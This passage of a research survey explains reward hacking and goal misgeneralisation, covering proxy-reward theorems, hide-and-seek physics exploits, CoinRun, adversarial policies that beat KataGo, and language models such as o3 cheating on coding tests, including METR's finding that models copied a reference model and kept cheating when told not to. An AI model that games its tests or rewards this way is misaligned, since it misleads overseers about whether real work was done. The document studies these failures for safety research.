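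An agent that chooses each action using only the current state can't commit to a coin toss in this way, so the proof for such agents uses geometry. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. If these visit counts are used as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the return under each reward function rises at a constant rate in one direction. If two reward functions rank policies differently, their returns rise in different directions. From any point with room to move on all sides, some small step therefore increases one return and decreases the other.

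This also explains which restrictions on the policies help. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room to move in every direction and the theorem still applies. Considering only a finite set does help, because its policies are separate points with gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is a useful unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking. The proof turns the slope gradually until some pair of policies is about to change places. The two are then tied, and a tie doesn't count as hacking. The cleaning robot's attic-and-bedroom proxy was of this kind.

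Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is a policy with low proxy return and high true return, which training would be unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds no matter how the agent searches, but it doesn't imply that any particular agent will go wrong.

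### What happens as agents become more capable

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) measured when agents go wrong. The researchers built nine faulty proxies for the true reward in four simulated environments, trained agents on each, and scored them by the true reward. Their main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. The table gives one proxy from each environment.

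| Environment | True reward | Proxy | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | short commutes | high average speed | stopped cars from merging |
| COVID-19 response | health, economy and political cost | health and economy only | imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection |
| Insulin dosing | low total cost to the patient | low health risk | gave more insulin, which cost more than it saved |
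| Riverraid, an Atari game | game score | staying alive with little shooting | flew better and also scored more |

Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward as the networks grew. In four of these, the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic simulation, small networks learned to let their cars merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks held their cars still on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp never got to work. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this, because those networks behaved differently.

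Other forms of capability had similar effects. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. More testing for infections gave the COVID-19 agent better information, and its true reward fell slightly. When the proxy in Riverraid put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

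Pan and colleagues found that these proxies correlated positively with the true reward in most cases, and hacking occurred anyway. Only average speed in the merging task had a negative correlation. A correlation describes the behaviour it was measured on, and training moves the agent away from that behaviour.

The experiments show that a proxy can pass every test with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. The Riverraid row shows that a capable agent can also do well on both the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers get rewards wrong.

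Since the change can be sudden, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect it automatically. Their detectors compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagged large differences. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would give 50%. One detector reached 88% on the COVID-19 task but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. Another reached 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the COVID-19 task. No detector worked on every task, though the figures are rough because each test included only 10 to 23 policies.

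In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the argument to far more capable agents. They accept that most known reward hacking is harmless and that designers can usually fix it by changing the objective. Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment well enough to maximise a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. By comparison, an untrained humanoid robot is useless but safe, because it falls over and lies there.

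Their argument depends on the assumption that almost all the outcomes such an agent could aim for are much worse than the present. If that is right, a slightly wrong target is nearly as bad as an arbitrary one. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good outcomes with the same faulty reward. Someone would still have to find that amount, and the sudden shifts Pan reported suggest that this could be difficult.

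### Repairing the reward

Watching what the agent does and patching the reward works only if somebody notices the bad behaviour and the patch doesn't open a new loophole, as one did for the creatures that were supposed to jump. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that patching by hand is slow and takes expertise in reinforcement learning, which many doctors and traffic planners don't have.

Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, automates the patching. It keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. In each round, a program trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy. A person says which run in each pair is better, and the program adjusts the correction to fit these answers. Where the written reward ranked a pair wrongly, the program tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better one's. In CoastRunners, the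 program would lower the value of the lagoon targets after someone preferred a racing run to a circling one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on three of Pan's simulations and on a small grid of squares where a robot waters tomatoes. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, usually with fewer comparisons, and it still worked when the reference policy was random. However, a program that knew the true reward judged all the comparisons, with some random errors, so the experiments don't test whether people could judge a traffic plan or a course of insulin. In the insulin simulation, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

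A designer can also do without a written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers while the agent trained on that reward. The network assumes that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

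where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 73%. Training changes the predicted rewards until these chances fit the answers people gave.

With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. It would be hard to write a reward for backflips by hand. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons from people, the agents made progress on most of them, but they failed to beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

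The method relies on people recognising good behaviour in the clips they see. A two-second clip of the boat in the lagoon would show it hitting targets, and a viewer might well approve. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but feedback would probably work only if viewers saw enough of the race to notice that the boat was making no progress around the course.

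A learned reward is also a proxy, and agents can exploit it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The clips being compared showed the agents' early, unskilled play, so the network learned only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

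*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward while pursuing it. Such an agent may have an incentive to steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. It can even choose actions that are worse under every reward function it considers possible. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it in this way. The agent in the Pong experiment had no direct reason to influence later answers because it trained only to maximise the current predicted reward, but an agent that planned over the whole learning process would have such a reason.

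### Reading the reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) keep the written reward but treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted. In their example, an engineer trains a robot to reach a target on a map with dirt paths and grass. The reward favours dirt over grass but doesn't cover lava, because the training map has none. A robot that takes this reward literally will drive through lava when it meets some.

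Their method infers which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write this one for the training map. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there, so both remain possible. The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava. In the experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally, even when the robots' sensors had no category for lava.

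The method's central assumption is that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method might help with the racing boat, supposing that scoring points goes with winning in training but not later. But the lagoon was part of the CoastRunners game that OpenAI trained on. One version of the method treats the behaviour that maximises the written reward in training as if the designer had demonstrated it. Applied to that game, it would infer that the designer wanted the boat to go round in circles.

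The method has other limits. Because the robot plans for the worst case, it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would keep away from an unexpected pot of gold. The experiments used small maps and rewards that are weighted sums of features. The method also requires solving planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in larger worlds.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The last group of remedies leaves the faulty reward in place and limits how far the agent pursues it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from why designers choose a proxy. Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. So they require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. They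 define reward hacking as training on such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy gets. They consider Skalse's condition too restrictive to be useful.

Their theorem gives a lower limit for the gain in true reward over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new and base policies spread their time over states and actions, and is 0 if they are identical. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1. If χ² is 2, the true gain is at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the minimum falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy. Training therefore penalises the agent more as χ² grows. The theorem covers only policies that never do anything the base policy would never do.

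Developers of language models already use a penalty of this type, but they base it on KL divergence, which grows more slowly than χ² when a policy starts doing things that used to be very rare. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, and training raises that to one in a hundred, lowering the chances of all other answers in proportion. The KL divergence is then only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100. If the proxy reward for that answer is far too high, the agent gains a lot of proxy reward for a tiny KL penalty. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a proof that, when extreme proxy rewards are common enough, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward.

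Even when rewards are not extreme, a model trained with a KL penalty still learns from the proxy's errors. *GARDO* (2025), a study of reward hacking in image generators, uses a known formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by exp(proxy reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If two images were equally likely at first and the proxy wrongly scores the worse one 1 point higher, then with β = 0.5 the trained model produces the worse image e² (about seven) times as often as the better one. A larger β reduces this factor but also reduces what the model learns from correct rewards.

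Another choice is whether to compare the two policies' actions or the situations that result. An insulin policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, which looks harmless, but over many hours the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual glucose levels catches this, but a penalty on unusual doses may not. Laidlaw and colleagues compared both penalties in Pan's simulations and the tomato gridworld. In their version of the insulin task, the patient's health is the true reward and cost is the proxy, the reverse of Pan's version. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

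| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

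The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks, but in the COVID-19 task it recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. The results also somewhat overstate what a designer could expect in practice, because they are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward has no sure way of picking the best one.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent against the worst true reward that fits the given correlation. In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 2, their formula raises the guaranteed true gain only from 0.19 to 0.20, but in their experiments the trained agents had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's. The correlation still places no constraint on the true reward where the trusted policy never goes, so the true reward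 there could be arbitrarily bad.

All these penalties need a base policy worth staying close to. For the boat, it could be a policy copied from human players, who rarely circle in the lagoon. But the penalty would also discourage a fast, legitimate route that no human had tried. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises KL penalties for the same reason. It proposes steering training towards policies whose reward changes little when they are slightly altered, arguing that the proxy tends to be more accurate for such policies.

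How far a policy may safely move depends on how much its designers know about the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked this out for rewards learned from comparisons. Earlier experiments had found that, as a language model moves away from its starting point, the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later falls. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

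σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of the true reward. In the most favourable case, with p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much human work raises the maximum gain by 38%. With a thousand comparisons, the maximum stops rising once K reaches about 7.6, and increasing K further only adds to the risk of exploiting errors in the learned reward.

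They tested the law on learned reward models of three sizes, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. The comparisons came from a larger reward model with 70 billion parameters, which also supplied the "true" reward. The experiments therefore measure how well a small model can substitute for a large one. The law also held when the comparisons contained random errors. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes, which the experiments did not test.

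## Learned game players: new tactics, wrong goals and hidden weaknesses

Most remedies for the racing boat change the reward or limit how far the agent pursues it, because the reward was wrong. But an agent trained on the right reward can still find tactics its designers thought impossible, or pursue a different goal when a game level changes. Even a program far stronger than any human can lose to a poor player that has found its weakness. Games are useful for studying these behaviours because their rules define what counts as winning.

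### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. The arena contains walls, two ramps and between three and nine boxes. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, so agents get no direct reward for using objects.

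| Games played (approximate) | Team | New tactic |
|---|---|---|
| from the start | both | running away and chasing |
| 25 million | hiders | building a shelter from boxes and locking it |
| 100 million | seekers | moving a ramp to the shelter and jumping in |
| 110 million | hiders | taking the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there |
| 380 million | seekers | climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter |
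| later | hiders | locking every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. Agents could ride a box, which the researchers call box surfing, because the simulation lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box it stands on, the box moves too, whereas a real person can't pull a box along while standing on it.

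The agents found other flaws. Some hiders left the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. Packt, a technology publisher, describes seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Emergent tool use*, calls this sort of exploit quite common. Evolved creatures exploited simulator bugs in a similar way. Here, though, the reward wasn't at fault, since a seeker that arrives on a box really does find the hiders, so a designer would have to change the physics to get rid of surfing.

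Testing the agents at one stage of training gave little indication of what they would learn next. With the standard sett, they needed 132.3 million games, or 34 hours, to learn to lock the ramps. Anyone who had stopped at 200 million games would have seen no surfing and could easily have concluded that the agents would develop no new tactics. When the researchers cut the amount of experience used for each update to a quarter or less, the agents never learned to lock the ramps.

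In a variant of the game, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. The hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which protected all the food at once. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### Why self-play keeps producing new tactics

The hide-and-seek agents learned by self-play, meaning their opponents used the same policy and improved along with them. An agent's opponents are part of its environment, so when they change, the value of its actions changes too, even though the reward stays the same.

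Before the hiders learn to build shelters, a seeker that fetches a ramp wastes time it could have spent chasing. Once the hiders sit in a locked shelter, a seeker that only chases gets −1 on each of the 144 steps after the preparation phase, or −144 in total. If it fetches a ramp, gets in after 50 steps and keeps the hiders in view for the other 94, it gets −50 + 94 = +44. Fetching a ramp is now worth 188 points more than chasing, so training makes it more common. The hiders then start losing, and locking up the ramps becomes worthwhile for them. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, because the competing agents keep setting each other new tasks. The opponents are also about equally skilled, which helps them learn, because a beginner who plays only experts loses whatever it does and so gets little information from the reward.

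This process doesn't go on for ever. Baker and colleagues think their arena probably has no seventh stage. The process also depends on variety. When they removed the walls and fixed the team size, the number of boxes and the starting positions, only two stages appeared. A new tactic also isn't necessarily better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always trains to beat its latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

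The score is a poor guide to what the teams have learned, because one team's gain is the other's loss. A flat score can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers therefore had to watch games and count how often agents moved and locked objects.

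The researchers also tested the trained agents on five other tasks, with some further training on each. The agents did better than both comparison groups on three of them. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch, even though they had built shelters in hide-and-seek. Seeing an agent use a skill in one setting was not good evidence that it could use that skill in another.

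### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin at the far right. A program generates as many different levels as needed, so memorising them doesn't help.

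In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and 0 for everything else. They then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

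In the training levels, going to the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies in every training environment but not elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof does not show how likely this is. More tests of the same kind can't reveal which goal an agent has, because an agent with either goal passes them all. Unlike the boat-racing agent, the coin-game agent scores badly in the new levels on the reward it was trained on.

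*CoinRun* (2023), a study of a possible remedy, repeated the training and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple script that kept moving right, with random jumps and no information about the coin, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than any pursuit of the coin.

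Langosco and colleagues then tried to find out which wrong goal the agent had learned. In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall or simply going right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which isn't quite right, since it continued past that point.

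The training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates the return from each situation and guides the training of the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin in view made no noticeable difference. So the policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals, and anyone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour.

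In another of their games, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one that it was heading for some goal and the other that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable. In a test on a grid of squares, paths that led to the goal's old position had a probability of about e^−14.1 with a goal and e^−30 without one, a ratio of roughly eight million to one.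 When a policy wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the method gave a 7% chance that it had a goal. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, however, and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### How much variety training needs

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that the agent also learned to find the coin anywhere if its position varied within the last 20% of every training level. But in a maze where the goal had always been in the top right corner, Langosco's agent kept relying on location until the goal was placed across quite a large area in training.

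*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese, every return lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this one. If the cheese is then somewhere else in every level, the same policy may get almost no return.

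Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets. The corner policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so a program that looks for high regret will keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. The designers don't need to know beforehand which wrong goal the agent might learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

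The experiments used three simulated mazes. To work, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be unusual in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked with 1%. The best combination worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one unusual level in 100,000.

However, that combination had the advantage of calculating the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only in simple games. A more practical version estimates it as the highest return the agent has ever had in a level. In a maze with keys and chests, the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. The agent had rarely done well in the unusual levels, so its regret there seemed small. The methods also need a way to produce unusual levels and a reward that is correct in them.

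Another approach is to predict the wrong goal from the way an agent was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most were trained to reach one object and then retrained to reach another. Brown and Young then gave each agent 276 new pairs of objects to choose between. They scored each object using the formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for human preferences, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had set aside for checking. Goals from the first stage of training still affected the agents' choices after the second.

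Such predictions may not carry over from one experiment to the next. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape rather than colour. Langosco's team, however, had trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour, choosing the yellow gem 89% of the time.

If a policy is simple enough, a designer can check for a wrong goal by reading it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent had learned to cross a small grid with lava and a goal in fixed places, but its tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. Tests confirmed this when the agent got stuck after the goal and lava were moved. By Langosco's definition, getting stuck looks more like incompetence than a wrong goal, but reading the policy revealed the fault before the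 tests did.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Go programs have been far better than the best humans for years, and they learn by self-play, so they have already faced enormous numbers of strong opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) nevertheless trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

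KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions examined for each move. The adversary used similar methods but trained only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. The researchers let it run KataGo's network on any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead, but they did not let it read the numbers inside the network. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

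The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and got a different attack. In Go, a player captures stones by filling all the empty points next to them. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, more than enough to beat the best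 humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. This is possible because strength at Go is an average over the positions that come up in normal games. KataGo had played only against itself, so its opponent had the same blind spot and would rarely have exploited it. An amateur sees the threat to the ring and defends against it.

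Ordinary testing would rarely find such a weakness. Suppose KataGo plays 10,000 games against normal opponents and never loses a ring of stones. A tester can then be 95% confident that it loses a ring in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such games, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. That figure applies only to normal opponents, so it can't predict results against an opponent that steers every game towards a ring. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

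Once the attack was known, people could use it without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. A match in July 2026 shows how unusual that win was. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report that treats the result as a remarkable achievement, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving two extra stones, with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move. The versions and time limits differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between giving nine stones and receiving two is very large.

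### How well the defences worked

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 this training had enabled KataGo to beat the original adversary, which won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a newer KataGo. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

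Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new attack each time. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They trained new attacks against every defence. The figures in the table come from their paper, except for the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI.

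| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defending program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
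| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | new ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The vision transformer results suggest that the old network design was not the cause. Even the original adversary, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games against it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents that choose moves as it does may never explore such positions.

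The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and the newly trained adversary won 4% at 4,096 visits. But the ninth adversary won 42% against the same version of KataGo, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as hard. One attack's failure doesn't show that a system is safe, because a tester can't know whether a better attack exists.

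In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computing, so that a program can train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations that defeat a trained player without first training an adversary. MADRID belongs to the same family of search methods as MAP-Elites, which found the elbow-walking robot.

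Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program change while opponents are learning to exploit it. Each of these attacks relied on a fixed version of KataGo, which an adversary could play until it found a weakness. Practising against a program that kept learning would be more difficult, though the program would also be harder to test.

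## Language models that cheat on coding tests

Unlike a game, which has a complete rule for who has won, a programming task usually comes only with tests, which run a program on some inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Developers of language models use such tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a model that passes the tests without solving the task earns the same reward as one that solves it. Researchers call passing the tests this way "reward hacking" or "cheating", though "cheating" describes what the submitted program does and need not imply a motive.

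### Training on tasks that a program can check

Before this training begins, the model has already learned to write code from a large body of text. It writes several answers to each task, and a program runs the tests on each answer and gives it a reward, often 1 for passing and 0 for failing. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers with one another, so it doesn't need a separate critic network like the one that helped train the coin-collecting agent. Each answer gets an advantage:

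advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven are honest and fail. The eighth makes the testing program stop early and report success, so it gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The cheat's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each honest attempt's is about −0.38. Training therefore reinforces the cheat and discourages the honest attempts, including any that were nearly right.

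If one honest attempt had also passed, both it and the cheat would have received an advantage of +1.73, and training would have reinforced them equally. If the cheat had failed the tests, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from this problem. A cheat therefore gets the largest advantage on problems that the model can't yet solve.

A cheat that is rare at first can still become common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes experiments in which each training step used 16 problems with 16 answers each, for a total of 102,400 answers over 400 steps. A model that cheated once in 1,000 answers would cheat about 100 times, even if training never made cheating more common. If a cheat is the only one of the 16 answers to a problem that passes, it has an advantage of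 about +3.87.

Comparisons between models suggest that this kind of training increases cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%, though this is only one pair of models on one test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, also studied what OpenAI's model o3 did when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grading program would reward. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 increasingly did what the program would reward as training went on.

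### What METR measured in 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models often cheated on RE-Bench, its collection of research engineering tasks. One task is to speed up a script that gives a language model some extra training. The score depends on how long the script takes, and the trained model's weights must stay close to those of a reference model. A script that simply copies the reference model meets this requirement in almost no time. METR found cheating in nearly every attempt at this task.

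METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero, whose report is for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results.

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

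All five figures are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. If each prompt had 20 runs and the true rate were 80%, results would typically vary by about 9 percentage points through chance alone, so the table can't show that any of these prompts helped. Given these figures, though, it's unlikely that any of them stopped most of the cheating.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, found that o3 cheated in all ten runs of the script task. Explicitly telling it not to copy the reference model made no difference. When the prompt also warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten. A drop that large is unlikely to happen by chance, but it comes from one task, and the project relied on another language model to identify the cheating. When the researcher rewrote the prompt as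 a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

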